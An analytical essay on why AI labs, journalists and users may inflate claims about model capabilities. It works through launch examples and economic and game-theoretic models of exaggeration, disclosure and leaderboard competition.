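# Inflated AI capability claims and the incentives of labs, press and users

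## How AI capability claims are made, and who gains from them

An AI capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do, such as a test score, a filmed demonstration or a sentence in a company's announcement. AI companies, or labs, make these claims whenever they release a model, and news outlets, ranking sites and users spread them. Most buyers, journalists and officials can't test a model thoroughly themselves, so they rely on these claims when they decide what to buy, publish or regulate.

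Critics argue that claims about AI capabilities regularly exceed the facts, and that this continues because labs, press and users all benefit. If they are right, exaggeration is what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. A lab that described its model soberly would lose customers to one that exaggerated, and a reporter who waited three weeks for outside tests would lose readers to one who published within the hour. This argument may be too easy to accept, since many people who use AI can remember a launch that disappointed them. The argument also combines several assertions that could be true or false separately.

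### One launch, from the post to the sale

On 22 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, a language model for programming and office work. It was an ordinary launch. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) called Opus 5.5 "the new leading model" and said it cost 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5.

The numbers came in a table of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The score is often the percentage of tasks that a model completes. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, examined nine rows comparing the new model with Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests jobs done by typing commands into a computer, the score rose from 52.3% to 66.4%. On a science benchmark from the same family, it rose from 29.0% to 58.7%.

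In one demonstration, an early tester migrated 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, a job Anthropic estimated would take an engineering team weeks. In another, a tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt and liked the graphics and polish of Opus 5.5 best. Outside evaluators had also tried the model, and one of them, METR (2026), published a summary the same day under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text.

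The first news stories appeared within hours. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) put the benchmark win over Fable 5.1, Anthropic's more expensive flagship, in its headline and reprinted the company's table as a screenshot. Franzen also compiled a price list covering many rival models, which is useful to buyers. A Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), attributed the comparison to Anthropic in its headline.

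Leaderboards are public rankings of models by benchmark score or by users' votes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten benchmarks into one index. Its entry *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists the model as first of 212, with a score of 58. On Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. By the week of 9 to 15 November, Opus 5.5 was fourth there with 1507 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

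Labs then cite ranks of this kind in their launch posts. Google's *Gemma 4*, which announced the models of that name, gives their places on what Google calls the "industry-standard" Arena leaderboard. The people who run the leaderboard also have a stake, because Arena sells evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the annualised revenue from that service at $100 million.

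Sales can start at once. Anthropic charged $4 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends to Opus 5.5 and $20 per million that the model writes. Some customers decide whether to use a model before the public has seen it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published at the model's launch in July, carried two dozen testimonials from companies with early access, all favourable. One company was already adopting the model for production work, and another planned to switch several of its uses to it.

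A model launch does not automatically raise the developer's share price. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises* (Moadel, 2026) reported that shares in Google's parent company fell the next day while other technology stocks rose. One day's trading proves little beyond that.

Google did not open Gemini 4 Argon to paying subscribers and developers until 13 October, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), so for thirteen days after the launch most people could read about the model but not use it. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, published 85 minutes after Google's announcement, reprinted the company's chart, found the scores impressive and asked for hands-on experience before getting excited, which was about all a reporter could do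 that afternoon.

### The choices behind a score, a rank and a demonstration

A benchmark score measures a model in a particular test setup, though it looks like a measurement of the model alone. The setup consists of the tools, prompts, number of attempts and computing budget that the testers allow.

A capability claim depends first on the choice of tests, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) shows. Argon came first on a benchmark of business automation, with 78%, and fourth on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 57%. On a test of factual knowledge, it had a lower hallucination rate than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (15% against 51%) because it abstained more often, but it also got fewer answers right (50% against 63%). A writer could truthfully lead with any of these results, and each would give readers a quite different picture of the model.

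A score also depends on how the test is set up. In a footnote to the Opus 5 post, Anthropic explained that one set of results came from an internal run with testing software it named, that each figure was the mean of five attempts per task, and that an older model stood in whenever a safety filter blocked the newer one. Disclosing this is good practice, and it shows how many settings there are. The way attempts are counted can by itself change a score considerably. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on any one try. Its expected score is 40% if the testers average five attempts, but about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵) if they count a task as solved when any of the five works.

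Maier's complaint about the Opus 5.5 table concerns another setting, effort, which governs how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic stated that it tested at maximum effort but, according to Maier, did not state the effort level for the Opus 5 column, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the setting. Maier describes this as missing information, not evidence of dishonesty. Maier also gives medium as the default effort level, while Artificial Analysis ranked the model first at maximum effort, where running the ten tests cost $8,708. Customers who keep the default are therefore not using the configuration that ranked first.

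A model's leaderboard rank also depends on which other models are listed. 凤凰网 reported that Meta's Muse Wonder model had 1511 points on Arena in two successive weeks of November but fell from third to fourth because a new Google model had entered above it. A higher rank can reflect only a small difference in how often people prefer a model. Arena uses the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a model that leads by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its direct comparisons. The leader in mid-November was 19 points ahead of Opus 5.5, so it should win about 53% of their comparisons. People vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the more accurate one. The results also depend on choices in Arena's rules for entering and testing models.

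A demonstration, in which somebody shows a system doing a task, proves that the system can do it at least once, under conditions the demonstrator picked. It usually doesn't include the number of attempts. Anthropic gave that number in one case, where Opus 5.5 cut the loading times of a web application in 39 of 40 runs. There is no such number for the 680,000-line migration, so a reader cannot know how many testers tried something similar and failed.

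### Possible gains and possible losses

A lab that makes a strong claim may win customers, attract capital and recruit researchers who want to work on the best model. Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that impatient investors with plenty of money reward developers for overstating how fast and inventive their work is.

Journalists and their employers gain readers, and those who stay on good terms with a lab may get the next model early. Users enjoy trying a new model, and the first to post a striking demonstration gains some standing. New subscribers have a reason to believe their money was well spent. Several of the firms that praised Opus 5 in Anthropic's post, such as the code-editor company Cursor, sell products that run on Claude, so praising the model also advertises their own products. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how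 ChatGPT became famous, calls the audience for hype a "complicit collaborator".

Inflated capability claims harm people other than those who gain from them, or harm the same people later. Buyers may pay for work the system cannot do. Policymakers may write rules for abilities that do not exist or, after a few false alarms, ignore ones that do. Researchers may pursue a result that was never well supported. A rival that makes more careful claims looks worse in comparison tables. Thais points out that when sellers exaggerate, the job of checking shifts to consumers, regulators and outside researchers, who often lack the equipment or access to do it.

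Each party may gain in these ways, but each also has reasons to be accurate. Labs sell to the same customers repeatedly, and business customers can run their own tests, as several of those quoted in the Opus 5 post had done. The Decoder's headline *Anthropic ships Claude Opus 4.8 as a "modest but tangible improvement"* repeated Anthropic's own description of that earlier model. That wording suggests that labs don't always make the biggest claim available.

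### Inflation, error, optimism and surprise

Inflation is the amount by which a capability claim exceeds what the released system does under ordinary or independent testing. For example, Anthropic reported 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when it launched Opus 5.5, while Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 60% in its article on Argon. By this definition, Anthropic's score is inflated by about six points. But the two runs may have differed in tools, time limits or number of attempts, and the cause of a gap can't be inferred from its size.

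One possible cause of an inflated claim is error, such as a bug in the scoring program. Errors can also push a score down, but a lab will probably search harder for the ones that make its model look bad. Another possible cause is honest optimism. People who have spent a year building something tend to believe in it, and they may describe what they expect it to do next year. Bareis describes promoters who do not care whether what they say is true, an attitude that is neither honest nor quite lying. A re-test cannot distinguish these states of mind. Doing so requires internal documents or a record of what a lab does after someone points out a mistake.

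Some claims sound inflated but are accurate. Maier saw two possible explanations for the doubled science score: either the new model really was twice as good at those tasks, or Anthropic had tested the old one under conditions that did not suit it. If the first is right, the claim was not inflated, and a reader who discounted it on principle was also mistaken.

The word "hype" blurs these distinctions. Thais defines AI hype as performance claims, "capability narratives" and descriptions of systems that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This definition usefully puts the burden of proof on the speaker, but it leaves out whether the claim is true. A correct claim counts as hype if a lab publishes it before the evidence, while sound scores on a misleading selection of benchmarks may not. The definition also leaves out the audience, which Bareis includes by treating hype as a social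 dynamic. But Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, which assumes what needs to be tested.

### Four claims to test

The information value of a capability claim is how much it should change a careful reader's estimate of what a system can do. Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being the best at programming, and the lab then says that it is. If labs with the best model always claim to have it, and other labs claim this a quarter of the time, the reader's estimate should rise to 80%. If the other labs claim it nine times in ten, the estimate should rise only to about 53%.

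Inflation makes scores less informative when the amount varies and readers cannot tell by how much. If every lab added exactly ten points to every score, readers who knew this could subtract ten and lose no information. Formal models of exaggeration depend on this difference.

The critics' argument therefore comes apart into four claims, which need different evidence.

1. Capability claims exceed what released systems do. Independent re-tests bear on this, along with audits of leaderboards and tests on questions that the developers have never seen. The sample has to include claims that held up, since a list of famous failures would show inflation in any industry.

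2. Each party gains from the excess. Sales, share prices, readership and experiments on users are relevant here, provided that they separate the reward for exaggerating from the reward for having a good model. The two usually arrive on the same day.

3. The parties reinforce one another. The evidence would be traces of influence: wording that passes from launch posts into news stories, or labs that change how they prepare models because a leaderboard rewards it. Game models can show that such a loop is possible. Showing that it exists takes observation, ideally of what happens when one party changes its behaviour.

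4. The claims lose information value. Here the test is prediction, that is, whether announced scores still forecast how models do in later independent tests and in ordinary work. Experiments on readers can add whether people discount what they are told, and by roughly the right amount.

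## Economic models of exaggeration

Economists explained decades ago why sellers might keep inflating their claims even when buyers allow for the exaggeration, and when buyers' corrections stop working. Their models were about company accounts, job markets and boxes of apples, so they need some adapting to apply to AI labs.

### Inflation that fools nobody

The economist Bengt Holmström modelled a worker whose employers cannot see ability directly, so they judge it from output. The worker puts in extra effort to look abler. Employers expect this and discount the output, but the worker still has to keep making the effort. Economists call this signal jamming. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found that the results hold qualitatively. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*,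 applied the idea to managers who raise this year's earnings by giving up good investments that outsiders cannot see.

For an AI lab, the model goes like this. A lab's system has quality *q*, and the lab publishes a claim

*c* = *q* + *b* + noise,

where *b* is inflation and the noise is luck, such as a good test run. Inflation costs the lab *k*·*b*²/2, so each extra point costs more than the one before. Generous test settings might supply the first few points cheaply, while later ones might take engineers weeks of preparing the model for a particular benchmark. The lab gains *x* for every point by which readers raise their estimate of its quality.

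Suppose quality has a variance of 100 across labs and luck has a variance of 25. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so typical distances are 10 and 5 points.) A high score is then partly luck, so careful readers count only 100/(100 + 25) = 0.80 of its distance from the average. If the average system has quality 50 and readers expect inflation of *b̂*, they estimate the quality of a system with claimed score *c* as 50 + 0.80 × (*c* − *b̂* − 50).

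One more point of inflation raises that estimate by 0.80 points, so the lab gains 0.80*x* and loses *k*·*b*. The lab keeps inflating until the gain equals the loss, at *b* = 0.80*x*/*k*. With *x* = 10 and *k* = 1, that gives 8 points. Readers who know *x* and *k* can do the same calculation, so they expect 8 points of inflation and subtract them. Their remaining uncertainty about quality has a variance of 20, the same as if no lab inflated.

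Exaggerating still costs each lab 8²/2 = 32 per launch, even though it convinces nobody. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on how managers communicate with markets, Jiang (2025) derives the same result for company reports and points out that managers would be better off if they could not manipulate them.

A lab that stops inflating its claims is worse off, because readers cannot see that it has stopped and go on subtracting 8 points. Their estimate of the lab falls by 0.80 × 8 = 6.4 points, so the lab loses 64 and recovers only 32. If all the labs stopped and readers took claims at face value, any lab could add 8 points, gain 64 and lose only 32. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, although every lab would prefer it to the present arrangement. Stein calls the managers "trapped" and compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying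 the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Announcing that it has stopped does not help a lab, since an inflating lab could make the same announcement.

In Stein's model, the more managers care about today's share price, the more they inflate their results. Stein was responding to a popular argument, which he found in the work of the economist Michael Jensen, that managers who care about the share price have no reason to try to fool competent investors, who cannot be fooled systematically. Managers of a firm short of cash care a great deal about today's price because the firm has to sell new shares at that price. A lab that pays for its computing by repeatedly raising money is in much the same position.

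When a firm's underlying earning power changes slowly, investors rely on its long record and give the latest figure little weight. Stein's formula gives that figure a weight of 0.27 if the variance of the real change per period is a tenth of the variance of the noise, and 0.62 if the two are equal. AI systems change within months, so old scores are a poor guide to a new model and readers have to rely on the newest claim. If the analogy holds, rapid real progress strengthens the motive to inflate, so a field can improve quickly while its claims are heavily exaggerated.

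### When readers do not know how much to subtract

The calculation so far assumes that readers know how much each lab wants to impress them. Jiang remarks that its conclusion that no information is lost does not seem to match the empirical findings on company reports. In a 2000 paper, Paul Fischer and Robert Verrecchia changed one assumption, so that only the manager knows *x*. Nguyen (2015) sets out the solution in *Reporting Bias*, a seminar presentation of that paper.

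A lab about to raise money may want badly to impress. A lab that already has more customers than it can serve may care much less, and outsiders often cannot tell which is which. Let *x* have a mean of 10, as before, and a variance of 400. If readers put weight *β* on a claim, a lab inflates by *βx*/*k*. Readers can subtract the average inflation, but the variation around it now acts as extra noise. With *k* = 1, the weight has to satisfy

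*β* = 100 / (100 + 25 + 400*β*²).

*β* appears on both sides because readers' trust and labs' behaviour depend on each other. If readers trust claims less, labs gain less from inflating them. Multiplying out gives 400*β*³ + 125*β* = 100, so *β* is about 0.469. The remaining variance is 100 × (1 − *β*), or about 53.

| | Readers know the motive | Readers do not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight readers put on a claim | 0.80 | 0.47 |
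| Average inflation, in points | 8 | 4.7 |
| Typical variation in inflation between labs, in points | 0 | 9.4 |
| Readers' remaining variance | 20 | 53 |

Average inflation falls while claims become far less informative, so someone who measured only the average gap between announced and re-tested scores would conclude that things had improved. The loss of information comes from variation in inflation between labs, so a good empirical test has to measure that variation too.

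The labs would all welcome an enforceable ban on inflation if readers knew their motives, but they disagree about it when readers don't. In that case, Nguyen's formulas imply that a lab with a motive above 20, twice the average, does better without the ban, because readers subtract too little from its claims. Raising the cost of inflation helps readers in this version. Doubling *k* raises the weight to about 0.61 and cuts the remaining variance to about 39.

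These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. With this mean and variance, a bell curve gives about three labs in ten a negative motive, meaning they want to look weaker than they are. That is surely too many, though a lab might conceivably want this, for example to avoid a regulator's attention. Research on company accounts gives some support to the direction of the effect. Fabrizio Ferri and colleagues (2018) studied 2006 rules that made American companies disclose more about executive pay, and so about managers' motives. Jiang cites their results as confirming that investors respond more strongly to earnings reports when they know more about what managers want.

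### Why vague claims survive

Inflating a benchmark score takes some work, but calling a product "the new leading model", as Anthropic called Opus 5.5, takes none. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places most earlier models at two extremes. In one, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. In the other, they can say anything at no direct cost, which economists call cheap talk.

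Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can convey some information, but only coarsely. The speaker in effect reports which of several ranges the truth lies in. In a simple case adapted from Columbia University lecture slides, the quality of a lab's system is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each lab wants readers to believe that its system is 10 points better than it is. Labs cannot credibly report exact numbers, because a lab with quality 50 would say 60 and readers would learn to disbelieve it.

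Two vague phrases, such as "solid" and "state of the art", can remain informative. Labs below 30 say "solid" and labs above 30 say "state of the art", so readers estimate 15 for the first group and 65 for the second. A lab at 30 would like readers to believe 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it has no reason to prefer one phrase to the other. Labs above 30 prefer "state of the art", but labs below 30 avoid it because 65 is further than 15 from the estimate they want. Adding a third phrase with its own range would give some labs a reason to switch phrases.

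In this example, seven labs in ten call themselves state of the art, but the phrase still carries information. Together, the two phrases cut the variance in readers' beliefs from 833 to 308. If labs wanted to look at least 25 points better than they are, their claims would convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired the original proof and confirmed the theorem.

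Labs may not fit this example, because it assumes that they want to look better only up to a point. A lab that always wants the highest possible estimate would call itself state of the art however good its model was. But *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh) shows that even such a speaker can make believable *comparative* statements. *Persuasive Puffery* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2014) applies this to advertising. When a seller praises one feature instead of another, buyers can infer that the unmentioned feature is relatively weak. A lab that leads its announcement with programming will attract programmers and put off some novelists. This is profitable when few people would have bought the product anyway, because the lab then has more buyers to gain than to lose. It fails if the seller can tell each buyer separately what that buyer wants to hear.

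American law tolerates vague praise, or puffery, on the theory that reasonable people ignore it. The marketing researcher Michael Thomas tested that theory on more than 219,000 Airbnb listings, where hosts often rewrite descriptions of an unchanged property. According to the University of Missouri's *Why 'charming' matters* (2026), adding a word such as "charming" or "cozy" raised bookings by about 0.2%, roughly as much as adding an objective detail. Guests' reviews showed no sign of regret, though a holiday flat is easier to judge after a weekend than an AI system is. An eBay study reported by Chicago Booth found that unsupported claims have limited effects when other sellers make promises that buyers can verify.

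### Silence about bad results

Now suppose that labs can leave out results but cannot lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they assume the box is empty. Sellers therefore reveal everything, from the best to the worst, and even a monopolist has to do so.

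This reasoning is the best theoretical ground for optimism about selective disclosure of benchmark scores. If four labs publish a score on a well-known test and a fifth does not, readers should assume that the fifth did badly. The fifth should then publish any score better than terrible, even if no regulator requires it.

Grossman's result holds only for claims that someone can check afterwards. He gives a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world as an example of a claim that can't be checked. Where checking is too expensive, a seller can guarantee the product against failure instead, and buyers will assume the worst of any seller who offers less than full cover. Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5 by the token, so customers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, which is the opposite of a guarantee.

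Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of evidence, provided that buyers can tell when he holds something back. Milgrom also found that when buyers can absorb only a few pieces, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one they were shown. Readers can reasonably treat a launch table with nine rows the same way.

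The argument's weak point is its assumption that buyers know how many results exist. Suppose a lab's scores on different tests are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If it runs 20 tests and publishes the best five, they will average about 86. If an equally good lab runs 40 tests and publishes its best five, they will average about 93. Readers who knew how many tests each lab ran could correct for the difference. Milgrom mentioned the case in which buyers cannot verify the number of results but did not explore it.

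Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the business. One answer that grew out of this work is that a silent manager may have no information to release. Jiang (2025) derives the consequence in another lecture of *Module 4*. If readers think there is a 50% chance that a lab never ran a certain test, and scores are again equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100, a lab that did run the test will publish a score above about 41 and hide anything lower. Readers lower their estimate for silent labs from the average of 50 to about 41. This is correct for the group as a whole, but it overrates a lab that scored 5, because readers can't distinguish it from labs that never ran the test. If the chance that a lab skipped the test is only 10%, the cutoff drops to about 24. As that chance approaches zero, so does the cutoff,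 and labs publish every score, as in Grossman's full disclosure result.

The theory therefore makes different predictions for famous and obscure benchmarks. Everyone assumes that a leading lab has run the standard programming tests, so if it leaves them out, readers will suspect that it scored poorly. There are so many other tests that nobody can conclude much from the absence of any one of them. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, add that bad news from outside can lead to the release of withheld results. If an independent tester publishes a score of 15, a lab that had withheld a score of 30 now has a reason to release it.

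### Reporters and raters

The models above let readers see a lab's claim directly. In practice a journalist or a ranking often stands in between.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, in *The Market for News* (2005), assumed that readers enjoy stories that agree with what they already believe. In their model, newspapers slant their coverage towards readers' beliefs even when they compete. All papers slant the same way if readers share a belief. If readers disagree, papers slant towards different groups, and only someone who reads several papers gets a balanced picture.

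Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) shows how slant can arise even if nobody wants flattery. In their model, readers want the truth but cannot tell which outlets are reliable, so they judge an outlet partly by whether its reports seem plausible. For example, a reader might think there is an 80% chance that a new AI model is a big advance and a 50% chance that an unfamiliar outlet is reliable. Suppose a reliable outlet always gets such questions right and an unreliable one does so 60% of the time. If the outlet reports a big advance, the reader's estimate of the chance that it is reliable rises to 59%. If it reports a disappointment, the estimate falls to 31%, even when the disappointment is real. A reporter who cares about the outlet's reputation therefore has a reason to report an advance.

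Both models predict slant towards what an outlet's audience expects, rather than hype as such, so an outlet with sceptical readers should play down real advances. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that the bias shrinks when readers learn the truth soon afterwards, and that competition can reduce it because outlets expose one another's mistakes. Quick, public re-tests of AI models should therefore discourage inaccurate claims by reporters as well as labs.

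In models of credit ratings, the rated company pays the raters. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller who collects ratings from several agencies and publishes the best. The published ratings are too high even though every agency is honest. With two raters whose errors are independent and typically 5 points in size, the better rating overstates quality by 2.8 points on average. If the product is harder to assess and the errors double, the overstatement doubles too. The result depends on buyers not allowing for the selection. AI systems are hard to assess, and a lab can choose among many benchmarks without paying anybody.

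*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models credit rating agencies that can inflate their ratings. The agencies do so when many investors take ratings on trust and the expected damage to an agency's reputation is small, and both conditions are more likely in a boom. Competition between agencies can make matters worse, because a company dissatisfied with its rating can go to another agency. Arena, which publishes a ranking and also sells evaluations, has some of the same incentives, but the analogy is loose because its ranking comes from users' votes rather than its own opinion.

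### The case for promising too much

Some sociologists have taken a kinder view of big promises than these models, which all treat inflation as a waste or a nuisance. Harro van Lente, in *Promising Technology* (1993), described how a promise about a technology, once enough people accept it, becomes a requirement that engineers and funders feel obliged to meet. Mads Borup and colleagues, in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), argued that expectations attract money, define people's roles and bind them to a shared agenda. People act on these expectations and so help to bring about the future they forecast. For example, Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double at regular intervals, became a timetable that the chip industry worked to keep.

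Exaggeration could be justified when an investment pays off only if others invest too. Suppose that a chip maker, a power company and a data centre builder must each invest 40. Each gets back 100 if the other two also invest, and nothing otherwise, so each will invest only if it thinks the chance of the others doing so is above 40%. If all three put that chance at 30%, nobody invests, although each would have gained 60 if they all had. A bold promise that raises everyone's estimate to 50% leads all three to invest. The promise was too optimistic when it was made, but it came true because the companies believed it, and all three ended up better off than they would have been with an accurate forecast.

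This argument is serious, given the enormous joint investments in AI, but it defends promises about the future. Inflation, as defined here, concerns what a released system does now, and a false statement about the present is a poor way to coordinate anyone. The power company needs to know that the others will build, but it doesn't need to believe that the current model can already do an accountant's job. An openly labelled target would be enough, as Moore's law was, without anyone overstating the chips already on sale. False claims about the present can also send money to the most boastful lab instead of a better one, and people who feel cheated may refuse to join the next project.

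Claims about the present and claims about the future are hard to separate in practice. Someone who demonstrates a prototype describes a system that exists and also promises a product that does not. Borup and colleagues also discussed the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that people close to the making of a technology see its uncertainties more clearly than users a little further away. Customers can therefore come to firmly expect what researchers only cautiously hope for, even if nobody lies.

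### When reputation restrains a lab

The signal-jamming example covers a single launch, but labs launch again and again. Suppose that readers trust a lab until an outside test exposes it, and afterwards subtract 8 points from everything it claims. An honest lab then avoids the wasted 32 at every launch. By inflating once, it gains 64 − 32 = 32 today, but if it is exposed it returns to the trap and loses 32 at each later launch. Let *d* be the chance of exposure and *δ* the value the lab puts on the next launch compared with this one. Honesty pays if

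*d* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1.

An 11% chance of exposure is enough to deter a patient lab, with *δ* = 0.9, from exaggerating. With *δ* = 0.6, the chance must be 67%, and with *δ* below 0.5, even certain exposure doesn't deter the lab.

Frequent launches should make labs patient in this sense, because the next launch is always close. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. But when models are replaced this quickly, people may have turned to a newer one by the time a careful re-test appears. And a lab that needs one large funding round to survive may care little about what happens after it.

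Reputational penalties also depend on readers being able to recognise inflated claims. Eight extra points are hard to distinguish from luck when luck alone typically moves a score by 5, and readers who punish every disappointing re-test will sometimes punish an honest lab. If readers cannot tell honest labs from exaggerating ones at all, they will discount the whole industry's claims. The exaggerating lab then bears only part of the loss and keeps its own gain. This is much less of a problem for business customers who run their own tests before buying than for journalists or the public.

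### How well the assumptions fit AI labs

The assumption of hidden effort fits AI testing well, because outsiders rarely see how a lab prepared a model for a test. Maier could not even establish the effort setting for one column of Anthropic's table. The economic models also don't assume that labs are dishonest. In Stein's version, managers know no more than investors about the firm's true value, yet they still inflate its results. This fits a developer who cannot foresee everything a new model will do once customers use it.

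Uncertainty about labs' motives is also plausible, since labs differ in their funding and in how urgently they need customers. But Fischer and Verrecchia's model treats motive and quality as unrelated, which is doubtful for labs. A lab that has fallen behind may have the most to gain from a good score. Inflation would then be largest for the weakest systems, and announced scores would understate the gaps between them and the strongest.

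The cost of inflation, *k*, is unknown and may differ between benchmarks. Scores are presumably harder to inflate on a test with secret questions than on one whose questions anyone can download. It is also unclear whether readers of AI news subtract roughly the right amount from the claims they read. Exaggeration deceives readers who subtract too little, and a lab with a real breakthrough has trouble convincing readers who subtract too much.

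## Game models and simulations of leaderboards

In the signal-jamming example, a lab gained a little from every extra point of inflation, but leaderboards reward rank. If a tenth of a point moves a lab's model from second place to first, the lab can claim to have the best model. If the model gains three points but stays fifth, the lab has little to announce. Labs competing for rank may never settle on a stable amount of inflation.

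### A contest for first place

In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) describe a benchmark as a game between an evaluator and competing labs. The labs know the general capability of each model, but the evaluator doesn't. Before the test, each lab decides how much effort to put into preparing its model for the benchmark, for example by training it on similar questions. This practice, called training on the test task or benchmaxxing, doesn't involve the actual test questions and often breaks no rule. In the game, it raises a model's score but not its general capability. The evaluator then ranks the models by score, and each lab gets the reward for its place minus the cost of its effort.

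Chen and colleagues assume that a more capable model scores higher for the same preparation, and that preparation has diminishing returns. They also assume that the extra preparation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises. If a weaker model needs 100 more training steps than its rival to reach 70%, it needs at least 100 more than its rival to reach 80%.

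A case with two labs shows what can go wrong. Without preparation, lab A's model would score 60 and lab B's 58. Each extra point costs $1 million, first place is worth $10 million, second place is worth nothing, and A wins ties. (A constant cost per point keeps the arithmetic simple.)

If neither lab prepares, A wins. B can then overtake A for slightly more than $2 million and collect $10 million. A can retake the lead for almost nothing, B can respond, and the scores climb. B won't go above 68, because reaching 68 already costs it $10 million, the whole value of the prize. If A reaches 68, B should spend nothing. But then A has wasted $8 million and should have spent nothing either. If A does spend nothing, B can again take first place for slightly more than $2 million.

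No pair of efforts is stable here. The losing lab should spend nothing, since its spending earns no reward. If B is losing, A doesn't need to spend anything either, which lets B overtake. If A is losing, B should spend only just enough to win, which lets A overtake.

Chen and colleagues prove this for any number of labs. If a lab can overtake the model directly above it for less than the difference in reward between the two places, there is no pure equilibrium, that is, no equilibrium in which each lab settles on one level of effort. They also prove that any pure equilibrium ranks the models by their true capability. If ties go to the more capable model, no lab spends anything on preparation in such an equilibrium. In the example, this would happen if first place were worth only $1 million, because B would have to spend more than $2 million to win it.

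Rankings are therefore most vulnerable when the stakes are high and the models' scores are close. Chen and colleagues expect scores to be close on old tests that all the leading models pass and on very hard new tests that they all fail.

### If labs are unpredictable

The abstract of *Leaderboard Incentives* states that current benchmarks induce games with no Nash equilibrium, the kind of equilibrium discussed here. However, the proof covers only pure strategies, and only cases where overtaking costs less than it earns. Chen and colleagues did not estimate what a place on any real leaderboard is worth to a lab.

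Labs may also vary their effort so that rivals cannot predict it, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that if labs choose from a finite list of effort levels, there is at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The two-lab example also has one, although its labs can choose any level. Each lab spends nothing 20% of the time. The rest of the time, A spends a random amount between $0 and $8 million and B spends between $2 million and $10 million, with every amount in the range equally likely. Neither lab can raise its average profit by changing its strategy alone.

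| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without preparation | 60 | 58 |
| Average inflation, in points | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Average published score | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Chance of first place | 52% | 48% |
| Average profit | $2 million | $0 |

With mixed strategies, the weaker model comes first almost half the time, so the result about correct rankings does not extend to this case. The labs together spend $8 million on average to compete for $10 million. Lab A, which would have kept the full $10 million if nobody had prepared, loses the most.

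The weaker lab also inflates more, so the average published gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.4. Because the amount of inflation varies unpredictably, readers can't simply subtract it. Large differences in capability remain visible. If the true gap were 8 points instead of 2, the weaker model would come first only 18% of the time.

### Equilibrium or arms race

Chen and colleagues describe the unstable case as an arms race. The term fits a leaderboard where labs can see one another's scores and submit a new version the following week, although in the two-lab example spending rises to a ceiling, collapses and starts again. "Equilibrium" fits better when labs must commit before seeing their rivals' results, as they often do at a launch. In both cases, labs keep inflating their scores, but the amount keeps changing. Critics who call exaggeration an equilibrium can therefore be right that the habit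 is stable even if the amount is not.

The instability comes from the sudden jump in reward between one place and the next. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, assume instead that labs maximise their win rate, the share of direct comparisons that their models win. A tiny lead then brings only a tiny gain, and a pure equilibrium exists if the returns to investment diminish quickly enough. The labs in this game invest in real capabilities, so the game does not describe inflation directly.

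Raman and colleagues also examined data from Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. If the models really are closer together, overtaking is easier and an arms race is more likely.

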